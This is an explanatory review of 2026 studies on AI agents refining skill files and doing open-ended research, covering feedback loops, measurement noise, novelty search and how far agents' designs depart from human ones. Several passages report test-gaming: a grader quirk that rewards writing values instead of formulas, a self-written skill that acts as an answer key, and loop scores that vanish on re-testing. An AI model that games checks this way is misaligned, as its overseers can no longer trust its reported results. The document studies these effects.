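*d*(*s*) = (average distance from *s* to each *p*ᵢ) / (average distance between two of the *p*ᵢ)

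The distance compares the words in two texts and gives extra weight to distinctive ones, such as commands and file paths. A value of 1 means that *s* is as close to the model's own skills as they are to each other. The experts' originals averaged 1.37, compared with 1.19 after five rewrites and 1.22 after thirty. The skills moved towards the model's own and then stopped, though the pass rate kept falling.

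Guo and colleagues also split every original skill into list entries, paragraphs, code blocks and other items, because a distance between whole texts can't show which parts disappeared. A language model judged how many of the ten samples contained each item, and whether the item survived in the rewritten skill. Across all the models and benchmarks, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten samples survived thirty rewrites, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. Items that appeared in none of the samples hardly ever came back once they had disappeared.

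An item could be missing from all ten samples by chance. To check, Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna write thirty more skills on each topic. Items missing from the first ten appeared in only 1.1% of the new skills. The models also had much the same gaps. On average, 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's, compared with 48% if the gaps had been unrelated. So having a different model do the rewriting would not help much.

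To test whether losing these items caused the drop, Guo and colleagues put lost items back into the thirtieth version and ran the agents again.

| Version of the skill | Pass rate on *SkillsBench* |
|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% |
| With lost items from inside the prior restored | 30.1% |
| With lost items from outside the prior restored | 34.5% |
| With all lost items restored | 35.8% |

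Restoring what the model would never have written recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points, twice as much as restoring the rest. In a reverse test, Guo and colleagues deleted each kind of item from the original skills, removing the same number of words each time. Deleting items the model would never have written lowered two models' scores by 4.6 points on average, while deleting other items made almost no difference. The reverse test used one run per task, so it is suggestive at best, but its result agrees with that of the restoration test.

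The largest losses came in an extra experiment on rewriting a company's policy for serving airline or retail customers. After thirty rewrites, one model's score fell from 64.0% to 25.6% and another's from 72.6% to 18.9%. A model can only guess at a particular airline's refund policy, and if a rewrite replaces the actual rule with a sensible guess, the agent breaks the rule.

Guo and colleagues then used the same comparison to improve skills. Their method, SkillDiff, leaves the expert's text unchanged, marks each item that none of the ten samples contains, and adds a note telling the agent to follow the marked items as written. The pass rate on *SkillsBench* rose by 4.8 points on average across six models. Much of that increase came from GPT-5.6-Luna, which gained 12.6 points, while the other five gained 3.2 on average. The smallest gain, 1.1 points, amounts to a single task. But all six models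 improved with no new information in the skill, which suggests that agents sometimes pass over unfamiliar instructions they have been given.

For discovery, the drift matters more than the size of the loss. A model that rewrites a skill without feedback tends to remove unusual content. If a skill did contain an unfamiliar principle, that principle would be among the content most likely to be lost.

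### How SkillOpt uses feedback

The results change a great deal when the model can see how its skills perform. Yang and colleagues use the general refinement loop in their method, SkillOpt, but limit how fast the skill can change. They compare this to training a neural network, where large steps can undo earlier learning.

In SkillOpt, the agent first attempts a batch of practice tasks, usually 40. A separate editing model, the optimizer, sorts the attempts into successes and failures and reads them in groups of eight. It proposes rules to prevent the failures and notes what to keep from the successes. It then merges duplicates, drops contradictions, ranks the proposals and applies only the best few. The limit falls from four edits to two during training. Each edit adds, deletes or replaces a passage in the skill. The edited skill then goes through the usual held-out test. *SAGE* (2026) notes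 that an edit can pass this test by luck.

A slower update runs once per epoch (one pass through the practice tasks). The agent attempts the same 20 tasks with the skill from the previous epoch and with the current one. The optimizer looks at which tasks improved, which got worse and which failed both times, and writes its conclusions into a part of the skill that ordinary edits cannot change. These conclusions must also pass the held-out test. The optimizer keeps separate notes for itself on which kinds of edit have worked.

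Yang and colleagues compared the resulting skill with other skills on tasks not used in training. Without a harness, GPT-5.5 scored as follows.

| Benchmark | No skill | Written once by a model | Expert-written | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (factual questions) | 77.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8 | 43.2 | 72.9 | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 33.1 | 51.7 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
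| DocVQA (document images) | 78.8 | 89.6 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.0 | 38.4 | 66.9 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 83.6 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 95.5 |

On average, SkillOpt skills raised scores by 23.5 points over using no skill, expert-written skills by 14.9, and skills a model wrote in a single attempt by 7.7. So skills written without practice sometimes help, contrary to what *SkillsBench* alone would suggest, but they are unreliable. On OfficeQA, a skill written in a single attempt lowered GPT-5.4's score from 50.0% to 20.4%.

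The spreadsheet row is the most informative for the first premise. GPT-5.5 wrote the single-attempt skill, which gained 1.4 points. In separate experiments, Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as both the agent and the optimizer, and the refined skill reached 77.5%. The same model did 34 points better once it could see scored attempts, and no stronger model was involved whose knowledge could explain the difference.

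Feedback can produce such a gain by giving the model information it had no means of knowing, such as how a particular test reads a spreadsheet, or by showing which of the many things the model might have written are worth including. Either explanation is plausible, because the final skills contain between 300 and 2,000 tokens and result from only one to four accepted edits. Counting how many of the refined rules also appear in skills the model writes unprompted, as Guo and colleagues did for experts' rules, would help distinguish the two.

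The component tests give a rough idea of which controls matter. Removing the limit on edits lowered scores by 1.8 to 4 points on the three benchmarks Yang and colleagues used. Removing the slower update and the optimizer's notes lowered the score by 22.5 points on SpreadsheetBench, but by less than 2 on the other two.

In the mathematics row, an expert's skill added almost nothing, while SkillOpt added 29 points. That gain more likely came from habits suited to one harness, such as how to use the available steps or settle on an answer, than from better mathematical reasoning. A new mathematical idea should work about equally well in either harness, but most of the gain disappeared when Yang and colleagues moved the mathematics skills between Codex and Claude Code. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 scored 40.8% on these problems without a skill, 56.5% with a skill trained there, and 42.4% with one trained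 in Codex. In Codex, it scored 35.2% without a skill, 78.4% with a skill trained there, and 48.0% with one trained in Claude Code. The spreadsheet skill moved from Codex to Claude Code with no loss, so its content must have been about spreadsheets or the tests and not about the harness.

### SkillEvolver and the comparison with experts

SkillOpt needs a supply of practice tasks, whereas *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single new task and a handful of attempts. An agent writes four different plans for the task, for instance using different software libraries or kinds of algorithm. Four fresh agents each try one plan. The first agent compares the attempts that passed with those that failed, looks for the knowledge that the successful ones relied on, and writes it into a skill.

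It then gives the skill to new agents that have seen nothing else and watches what goes wrong. This test can show that agents never open a skill that looks fine, which happened often in the *SkillsBench* runs and which the writer could not notice by rereading its own work. Another agent with no memory of the process checks every revision for answers copied from the practice task. The procedure has two rounds.

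On 83 tasks from *SkillsBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 29.9% of attempts with no skill, 43.6% with expert-written skills and 56.8% with evolved skills. A model can therefore write better skills for these tests than the experts did. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains that figures from different papers are not directly comparable because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions.

The qualification is needed because the two kinds of writer had different information. The evolving agent saw eight scored attempts at a practice version of the same task before the final test on a held-out version. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also consider it legitimate for an agent to read the practice task's tests and reference solution, as long as nothing leaks from the held-out version. If an agent reads them, some of the knowledge in its skill comes indirectly from a human expert.

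Under one of their rules, the agent leaves out of the skill anything it thinks a model would probably know from training. Rewriting without feedback does the opposite, keeping familiar content and dropping the unfamiliar. The model can only guess at what it knows, so some of what remains in the skill may not be new to it. Still, the rule and the scores together make a strong reading of the first premise hard to defend, since skills do end up with useful content that their writer would not have produced unprompted.

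### Whether refined skills carry over to changed tasks

A high score on a second version of a task could come from a procedure that works generally or from details that the two versions share. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for distinguishing these two explanations. It has 180 tasks in 30 families, and all tasks in a family require the same underlying procedure.

The agent first works through three learning tasks from each family: a standard case, a case that needs something extra, and a case that looks different on the surface. After each task, a model may write or revise a skill using a summary of the attempt and the verifier's feedback. The skills are then frozen, and the agent attempts three harder tasks. One hides the need for the procedure in a broader request, one has a shortcut that would pass a superficial check, and one requires combining the procedure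 with others. The agent also repeats the learning tasks with the frozen skills.

A skill that mainly stores fixes for particular tasks should improve results only on repeated tasks, while one that contains a reusable procedure should also help with harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with an incomplete human-written skill and revised it. Its success rate on the repeated tasks was 51.1%, against 37.8% without skills, but on the harder tasks it was 38.9% with or without them. Among the harder tasks, it did better on broader requests and worse on those with a shortcut, which left the average unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 4.5 points on the harder tasks when it updated its skills after every learning task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points when it revised its skills. Lei and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and settings and conclude that agents often adapt locally but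 rarely form robust reusable skills.

Lei and colleagues also gave some agents the records of earlier attempts instead of skills, and the records often worked better. The skills came from those same attempts, so the skill writers left out something useful that was in the records. This may be the same loss of unusual detail that Guo and colleagues found, but Lei and colleagues did not test for that.

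These results are harder to reconcile with SkillOpt's than they first appear. SkillOpt's final tasks are new, but they come from the same benchmark as the practice tasks, so a skill can score well by capturing what that benchmark's tasks have in common. A skill that Yang and colleagues trained on one set of olympiad problems added 1.3 to 3.7 points on a different set. Refined skills seem to generalise well across tasks of one type and much less well when the type changes. A new principle would be valuable because it applies beyond the cases that suggested it, and there is little sign of that here.

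### What kind of knowledge feedback adds

Feedback would have helped with some of the skills that models wrote for *SkillsBench*. One was for calculating the mass of a part from a 3D scan, stored in a file format that does not record units. The model's skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and included a script to convert them. The expert's skill gave the opposite warning, that no conversion was needed. Both agents that used the model's skill ran the script without question. They did every other step correctly but reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

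Millimetres are a reasonable guess for a 3D scan. The model could not have worked out by reflection that the guess was wrong here, but one failed attempt would have shown it. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept millimetres too. So the missing knowledge was a fact about what one test's author had assumed, and it would be of no use anywhere else.

Only feedback from outside the skill can correct an error like this. SkillAxe, a method that Guo and colleagues mention, runs the agent and grades the run against rules drawn from the skill itself, so a run that converted from millimetres as the skill instructed could still score well.

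Another self-written skill explained how to stop the elements of a web page from jumping around as it loads. It named the components that caused the trouble, listed the identifiers that the tests would check, and gave an order for the repairs. The model knew none of this beforehand and found it by looking through the task's files. Li and colleagues call the skill an answer key. Agents passed with it and failed with the expert's skill, which contained only general advice.

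A skill for reading heart and breathing rates from radar signals was closer to a general procedure. The model's version was a script whose plausibility check was too loose to catch the script's own implausible output. The expert's version included a second, independent calculation of the rates for comparison. Engineers have long used such cross-checks. An agent told that its output was wrong might well have added one, which would have improved the skill without adding anything new to signal processing.

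Refined skills also add knowledge of the agent's own habits. Yang and colleagues describe recurring errors such as searching the wrong source, writing the answer in the wrong format and failing to check what a tool returned. A rule against one of these errors may be very valuable to a model that keeps making it. How much such a rule helps depends on the model, which may partly explain why a spreadsheet skill trained on GPT-5.4 added 9.4 points for one smaller model and only 3.0 for another.

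None of these papers reports a new principle. Yang and colleagues describe their skills as procedural, and SkillEvolver's agents choose among existing libraries and types of algorithm, which is refinement or recombination. But these experiments would have had trouble detecting a new principle. Every *SkillsBench* task has a reference solution, so a known method is always enough to pass, and an agent that found a new one would get the same score. The most open-ended test is three tasks in which an agent made programs for graphics chips run faster, and SkillEvolver's skills raised the average speed-up from 1.16 to 1.51 times. These tasks have no fixed best answer, so a new technique could in theory raise the score, but so could a better choice among known ones.

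The feedback also limits what an agent can learn when it writes a skill. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, so the eight scored attempts in SkillEvolver provide at most eight bits, which is enough to choose between a few hundred alternatives the model has already thought of but not to describe a new one. The traces carry far more information, including error messages, file contents and the output of every command, but in these experiments they describe ordinary files and tools that people already understand. Even a real anomaly in a trace shows only that something is wrong. Astronomers could not tell from the anomaly in Mercury's orbit which assumption to give up.

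## Why a loop that keeps only higher scores stays near its starting point

A radical idea may fail to reach a skill because the model never proposes it, or because the loop discards it for scoring badly at first. The argument's second and third premises cover these two possibilities, and several experiments from 2026 test them.

### Hill climbing on seven scores

Suppose a method has seven possible versions, arranged in a row, with these scores:

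50, 58, 61, 55, 52, 70, 84

A hill climber starts at the left end. It tries the next version and moves only if the score goes up, so it goes from 50 to 58 and then to 61. The next version scores 55, so the climber stops at 61. Mathematicians call the version with 61 a local optimum, meaning that it scores higher than its neighbours but isn't the best overall. To reach 84, the climber would have to accept 55 and then 52, and the scores so far provide no evidence that doing so would help.

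The result depends on where the climber starts, how far it can move in one step, and which scores it accepts. If it started at 70, it would reach 84 in one step. If it could jump three places at a time, it could go straight from 61 to 70. If it accepted any score above the original 50, it could also cross the dip.

This picture may not fit language models, mainly because a model can make a long jump by rewriting a whole skill at once. But refinement methods often discourage such jumps. SkillOpt makes at most four edits at a time, and its validation gate rejects any that don't raise the held-out score. *SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires an edit to raise the total score and also to break no more than a small share of the tasks that the old skill got right. This protects users from unexpected failures, but the loop could also reject a new approach that solved thirty more tasks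 because it failed on ten old ones, a small case of Kuhn-loss.

In SkillBoost's exploration step, the base model writes several repairs for the same fault, some cautious and some bold. These repairs come from the model's prior, so the step helps only if the prior contains something useful that the loop hasn't tried.

### How far models look from their best attempt

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, tested whether models make long jumps when nothing stops them. They asked a model to find the lowest point of a hidden function in 50 guesses. The model knew only the permitted range and the results of its own earlier guesses. Its main rival was CMA-ES, a standard algorithm that makes random guesses within a cloud of points, then moves and reshapes the cloud according to which guesses did best. These are the averages for three models, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2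 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Problems | Model won | CMA-ES won | Range explored by model | Range explored by CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented functions with many low points | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 problems based on physical systems | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 standard problems, two dimensions | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 standard problems, five dimensions | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

The models mostly searched greedily, repeatedly making small changes to the best guess so far. In a separate test, Redko and colleagues gave them ten random points and asked for five more. The next guess was always closest to the best of the ten, even when the researchers told the models to use a strategy that balances exploring with refining.

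Greedy search worked very well on the invented functions, where almost any downhill path led to a good solution, but it failed when the lowest point was isolated. DeepSeek-V4-Pro explored 71% of the range on the invented functions, more than CMA-ES did, so models don't always search greedily.

Redko and colleagues then tested models on a practical task, writing kernels (small programs that do heavy arithmetic on graphics chips), with Qwen3-Coder-Next replacing DeepSeek-V3.2. The models wrote kernels in either CUDA, a widely used language, or TVM IR, a much rarer one, and revised them over five rounds with feedback. In CUDA, feedback generally helped. On one set of 100 problems, the share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kernels that ran correctly rose from 43% to 73%. On the same problems in TVM IR, the share fell from 44% to 35%. Keeping the best version would have prevented that fall, but it wouldn't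 have produced a gain like the one in CUDA.

The agents also handled unusual problem sizes poorly. On the benchmark's normal sizes, the agent writing TVM IR did about as well as MetaSchedule, a conventional program that tries variants of a kernel and learns which are fast. When the researchers shrank the inputs, for instance from matrices with thousands of rows to ones with 128, MetaSchedule beat the agent on 65% to 71% of kernels. In a related test with CUDA, telling the model to pay attention to the input size made no measurable difference. For one operation, three values of the main settings accounted for up to 78% of the kernels regardless of size, and poorly suited settings made kernels up to 1.76 times slower.

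So feedback helped least where the model knew least, which supports the part of the third premise about the prior. However, the CUDA and TVM IR tasks differed in form as well as in familiarity, as Redko and colleagues acknowledge. And if models struggle with a rare programming language, they will probably also struggle with a radical idea that nobody has written down, but the study didn't test that.

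Newer models have overtaken all four models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the four, now ranks below the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in independent comparisons. A stronger model might search more widely, although among the three models in the first experiment, the larger ones were not consistently less greedy.

### Settling early on Kaggle

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared agents with people on ten tasks from Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. The agents used GPT-5 or Qwen3-32B, both since superseded, and had eight hours and at most ten complete attempts per run. GPT-5 also scored each attempt from 0 to 4 for how much it differed from the agent's earlier ones. Its scores agreed fairly well with human annotators' scores on 300 attempts (a correlation of 0.73).

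Both people and agents tried fewer new approaches as they went on, but the agents settled sooner. Bhushan and colleagues classified steps in the Qwen3-32B agent's reasoning. Early in a run, the agent considered a fundamentally different approach in about 75% of these steps. By the end, it did so in about 25%, and more than half the steps were about tuning the current approach. In one GPT-5 run on recognising diseases in cassava leaves, the agent found an approach unlike any in the human solutions by its third revision. It then refined this approach until the end of the run and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

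Part of the difference may come from the set-up. An agent with ten attempts has more reason to settle early than a person with weeks. The main agent program, AIDE, also expands whichever solution has the highest score, so hill climbing is built in. But in a smaller test of another agent program, with Qwen3-32B on three tasks, replacing greedy search with two less greedy strategies made little difference.

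Although the agents settled early, their solutions were unconventional. Bhushan and colleagues also scored how far solutions departed from everything people had published for the same competition. GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42, nearly double the 0.74 of gold-medal notebooks, but only 21% of its runs would have won any medal. The novelty score is a rough guide, since solutions written for a different competition scored 2.39. Still, the result goes against a simple version of the third premise, because these agents did leave the familiar approaches. They lacked a way of telling which unfamiliar approach deserved more work, and of making it succeed.

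### Gains too small to measure

The climber in the row of seven knew every score exactly. An agent's score varies from one attempt to the next, so a real loop can keep a worse skill because it scored well by chance. Ren's team argues that this is the main reason loops stall. Their Resolution Hypothesis is that models do propose better skills, but the tests are too noisy to identify them.

A bit of arithmetic shows how serious the problem is. If two versions of a skill have true pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each gets *n* independent runs, the standard error of the measured difference is

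√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*).

A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference only if it is at least two standard errors. For 60% and 62%, the sum inside the brackets is 0.24 + 0.2356 = 0.4756, so *n* must be 4 × 0.4756 / 0.02², or about 4,800 runs of each version. For 60% and 80%, *n* is only 4 × 0.40 / 0.2² = 40. With these numbers of runs, the measured difference would still fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. Ren's team uses a stricter standard that gives a real improvement an 80% chance of passing the threshold, which roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

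| True pass rates | Runs of each version, two standard errors | Runs of each version, 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 62% | 4,800 | 9,300 |
| 60% and 65% | 750 | 1,500 |
| 60% and 70% | 180 | 350 |
| 60% and 80% | 40 | 80 |

Real tests can need fewer runs, because an agent passes some tasks every time and fails others every time. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for this. If a fraction *ρ* of the answers switch between right and wrong when the same version takes the test twice, detecting a gain of Δ takes about 4*ρ*/Δ² questions. With *ρ* at 10%, detecting a two-percentage-point gain takes about 1,000 questions. In the paper's experiment on an agent's memory system, the later gains were too small to detect reliably with 308 questions.

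Loops usually choose between versions with far less evidence. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the loops in Ren's study used at most 18 validation tasks, with one attempt at each. If the starting pass rate is 60%, 18 runs of each version can reliably detect only differences of about 35 percentage points or more by the stricter standard in the table.

To check that better skills existed, Ren's team had a model write 100 skills from its attempts at ten tasks, then tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The average pass rate was 49.2%, and the best skill reached 57.5%. Some of that gap is luck, because the best of 100 skills would score above average even if all were equally good. A more careful comparison picked the best skill for each task and subtracted what luck alone would produce, which left an advantage of a little over three points. This supports the claim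 that helpful skills exist, but noise can hide a gain this small.

The selection methods couldn't detect these gains. Comparing two skills on a single attempt per task identified the better one 49.7% of the time, and language models acting as judges did no better. Over whole runs, the loops' own scores rose by 7 to 9 points, but when the researchers re-tested the same skills eight times per task, the change was between a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 3.2.

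These results change the second premise. A loop keeps the skills that *measure* higher, and on a noisy test that can be close to keeping skills at random. Keeping a worse skill by mistake can carry the loop across a dip in quality, but nothing then steers it towards better skills. Ren's team compares the process to an unguided random walk, in which separate runs of the same method drifted about two to five points apart.

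A record of failures can make the problem worse if it includes ideas that were never tested. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds of an agent developing skills for a robot. The log listed an untested idea as a failure, which discouraged the agent from exploring a direction that might have helped. The researchers then changed the log to separate ideas the agent had tested and rejected from those that had never run.

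### Large gains and grading shortcuts

Noise hides small gains much more than large ones, so a new principle that immediately raised the pass rate from 60% to 80% should be kept. But better measurement won't help an idea that starts out worse, because even with exact scores the loop would always reject a drop from 60% to 55%.

Some large gains come from quirks in the grading. Ren's team examined the biggest reported gains on twelve benchmarks, rule by rule, and added only the most promising rule to the original agent. That one-sentence rule typically recovered 90% of the gain. For example, the released grader for SpreadsheetBench treats a cell with a formula as empty unless the formula's result has already been calculated, so an agent could gain many points just by writing values instead of formulas. After Ren's team repaired the faulty evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to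 0.8.

The audit casts doubt on SkillOpt's largest gains, some of which came from SpreadsheetBench and LiveMathematicianBench. SkillBoost's best results, including a rise from 28.6% to 76.0% in mathematics, come from the same two benchmarks. However, when Ren's team tested a lighter version of SkillOpt on SpreadsheetBench with formulas properly calculated, it still improved all six models, by 1.9 to 6.6 points on average over many runs.

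The Resolution Hypothesis therefore explains a good deal about current skill loops but less about discovery in general. The tests of selection used only one benchmark, and the study leaves out systems that improve programs whose scores don't vary between runs. Such systems have made steady gains elsewhere. A loop searching for a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications can count the multiplications exactly, so if it gets stuck at a local optimum, noise won't be the cause.

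### Rewarding novelty and keeping an archive

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, whose work Raileanu drew on in her talk, proposed a more drastic remedy than better measurement. They study what they call deceptive objectives, where progress on the obvious measure leads the search the wrong way. Their standard example is a simulated robot in a maze. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that if the program rewards robots for ending up near the exit, the search often converges on a dead end that is close to the exit in a straight line. Robots that start along the right route have to move away from the exit at first, so the program discards them.

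Novelty search ignores the exit. It rewards a robot for ending up somewhere that earlier robots did not. If *x* is where the robot stops and *μ*₁, …, *μ*ₖ are the *k* nearest stopping places on record, its reward is

(distance from *x* to *μ*₁ + … + distance from *x* to *μ*ₖ) / *k*.

Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, stopping there scores almost nothing, and the search spreads through the rest of the maze until a robot reaches the exit. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) found that novelty search significantly outperformed searching for the goal directly, both in mazes and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested each method 100 times in a very deceptive maze. Searching for the exit directly never succeeded, novelty search succeeded 48 times, and a related method that rewards unexpected behaviour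 succeeded 67 times.

Rewarding novelty suits mazes because a maze has a limited number of places to stop, and one of them is the exit. Skills can differ in endless useless ways. Someone also has to decide what counts as different, which is easy for positions in a maze and hard for ideas. The Kaggle agents already had novelty without much success, so rewarding more of it would probably not have been enough.

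An archive balances novelty and score by grouping similar solutions and keeping the best one in each group. In the row of seven scores, if every version had its own group, the archive would keep both 55 and 52, and the search could build on them to reach 70. If 55 and 52 shared a group, the archive would keep only 55, and a search that moved one place at a time would stop there. Choosing the groups therefore requires some idea of which differences matter.

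### Organon and its changing search method

Organon, an agent built by researchers at Huawei, can change such choices during a search. In *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent wrote programs in batches. Between batches, it could rewrite its rules for which programs to build on, which to keep and how to test them. It could also undo changes that didn't help. The task's scoring rule and the budget of 100 candidate programs stayed fixed.

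One of its tasks was a programming-contest problem about stacks of boxes. The agent noticed that redesigning a program had produced big improvements only when the program was short, below about 27 kilobytes. It then found that its rule of keeping the top scorers had been removing the short programs. It changed the rule to protect the best short programs even when longer ones scored higher, whereas a hill climber has no reason to keep a lower-scoring program. The agent's final score was 3,451, and the best of three rival systems scored 2,083.

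On ten contest problems of this kind, all run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Organon came first every time and beat the strongest rival's average by 20.5%. On two geometry problems, it did slightly worse than two of its rivals. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it may have found a good arrangement there and been unable to find a different one. If so, revising the search method didn't remove the danger of local optima.

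It is also unclear how much the revisions contributed, because Ahmed and colleagues didn't run a version of Organon without them. They report that on 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. But that revision typically came after only four of a possible 100 candidates, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point even without revisions. The scoring rule is also fixed, so Organon can change how it searches but not what counts as success.

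### The Little Scientist and its Kuhn agent

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tried to produce paradigm changes on purpose. The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. An agent using GLM-4.7 (since superseded by GLM-5 and later versions) had to state a hypothesis, predict its score, write the code, run the test and explain any difference from the prediction.

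After several rounds without improvement, a second agent took over, which Smith named the Kuhn agent. It used the same model but did not receive the history of past attempts, because a model that reads a long record of one approach tends to continue it. Its prompt contained an assumption to question and an inspiration from another field. In one example, the assumption was about how genetic mutations combine, and the inspiration was the way architects design buildings to survive the failure of one part.

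The project produced a program, DALE, that scored higher on average than STREME, a standard tool for the same task. On data for 132 proteins, DALE averaged 0.842 and STREME 0.803, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DALE also ran eleven times as fast. It mostly combines known techniques, though Smith considers two of its strategies new to the field.

To find out what the elaborate method had contributed, Smith tested ten versions of the loop, most of them with some part removed, and ran each version ten times for 15 rounds. For comparison, he had the same model write separate programs from scratch, without feedback, and calculated the expected score of the best of 15. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat that score on the practice benchmark. The full method scored 0.794, well below the 0.846 expected from the separate attempts, and used seven to eight times as much text. The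 best loop scored 0.890 with almost nothing in its prompt except the problem, the scoring interface, the starting program and the last attempt.

Even that lead disappeared on new data for 53 proteins, where the best program from the simple loop scored 0.874 and the best of 197 separate attempts scored 0.876. In one run of another loop, the score on new data fell from 0.844 to 0.699 while the practice score kept rising. Three open-source systems that keep populations of programs reached about 0.85 to 0.86. A modified version of one produced a program that scored 0.882, but two repeats scored 0.805 and 0.702. Smith concludes that no process "reliably exceeded what its prior contained".

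If so, the model could also have written the Kuhn agent's new ideas without the loop, and the random prompts would only have changed which part of its prior it drew on. This is plausible, but the evidence about the Kuhn agent is indirect. Smith writes that the experiments showed the agent to be unnecessary, but none of the ten versions removed it alone. He also introduced it at about the time he replaced a poor benchmark and restored feedback that the software had been deleting, so the improvement that followed doesn't show that the agent helped.

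The results also come from one model and one well-studied problem, on which very different methods reached almost the same best score. Organon's contest problems left much more room for improvement. A fairer test of the Kuhn agent would use a problem like those and compare two loops that differ only in whether they include the agent.

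## What agents produce when the research question is open

Skill refinement changes a file of instructions, but research also includes choosing a method, designing experiments and interpreting the results. In 2026 several groups gave agents whole research tasks, mostly in AI. The agents beat experienced people on some tasks and failed badly on others, depending largely on whether they had a clear score to work towards. Even when they succeeded, they nearly always refined or recombined known methods.

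### How far agents' designs lie from human ones

*When AI Designs AI* provides the most direct measurement. The researchers collected 327 human entries for six tasks, including identifying birds in photographs, labelling the emotions in a text and forecasting time series. They split each method into modules. A bird classifier, for example, might have one module for the network that reads the image and another for the way it combines several predictions. Language models drafted a list of the modules and the options people had used for each, and human experts corrected it. The researchers could then describe every method, human or agent-made, by the option it used for each module.

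The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. For an agent's method *a*, what matters is the distance to the nearest human method *h*:

*d*(*a*) = the smallest value, over all human methods *h*, of (number of modules in which *a* and *h* differ)

Six agent programs worked on each task, once with access to human papers and code and once without, for a total of 72 combinations. Each agent had 24 hours on one GPU and could submit up to ten methods. Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 combinations, eight of them on labelling emotions. On one forecasting task, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the best human result.

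| Agent's method compared with the nearest human one | Share of methods | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice in every module | 45.3% | Refinement at most |
| Different choice in one module | 28.4% | Mostly recombination |
| Different choices in two or more modules | about 23% | Mostly recombination |
| Does not fit the list of modules | 3.2% | Possibly radical |

The researchers report that 96.8% of the agents' methods fall inside the human design spaces. This figure makes the agents look slightly more conventional than they were, because when an agent used an option that no human had used but that fitted an existing module, the researchers added the option to the space and counted the method as inside it. The agents added options in 4.7% of their choices. Such an option could be a radical discovery, but few of these choices are likely to rest on a new principle, because an option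 missing from a few dozen papers on one task can still be familiar elsewhere in machine learning.

None of the 23 methods outside the design spaces reached the top quarter of scores for its task. That fits the claim that unfamiliar ideas score badly at first, although the agents had little chance to develop them with ten submissions. Larger departures from human methods occasionally worked. The best agent-made method for forecasting weather data beat the human record and differed from every human method in at least three modules. All ten record-matching combinations relied on averaging the predictions of several models, a technique people have used for decades.

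The harness seems to have a large effect on how far an agent departs from human designs. MLEvolve, a research agent built around a search procedure, differed from the nearest human method in three or more modules 57.2% of the time. The Codex agent stayed much closer to human designs, though both agents ran on GPT-5.5. MLEvolve also finished last in the overall ranking, so its wider search didn't lead to better results here.

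Agents rarely looked up earlier work. Five of the six programs could search the internet, yet they looked for existing methods in only 2 of 60 combinations. When given papers and code, the agents opened 5.4% of them. The human designs they reproduced therefore came mostly from what the model had learned in training.

These shares would be easier to interpret alongside the same figures for human researchers. A typical human paper also keeps most of an earlier method and changes one or two parts, so a new human method might well have a distance of one or two. The study is good evidence that agents mostly refine and recombine, but much weaker evidence that they do so more than ordinary researchers do.

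### Two research questions without a score

The agents in *When AI Designs AI* still had a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without one. An agent worked on the central question of each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so it could not have seen the answer in training or found it online. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

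One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving a different kind of data than expected. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for graphics chips, and full web access.

The persona paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 and the paper on tables scored 1, both clear rejections. The graders rated their originality 3 and 2 out of 4, respectively, noting new datasets and some new methods built mainly on earlier work. The papers recombined existing ideas in ways that were not very useful. One of the persona agent's minor findings interested the graders. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but training it only on the style of such answers did not.

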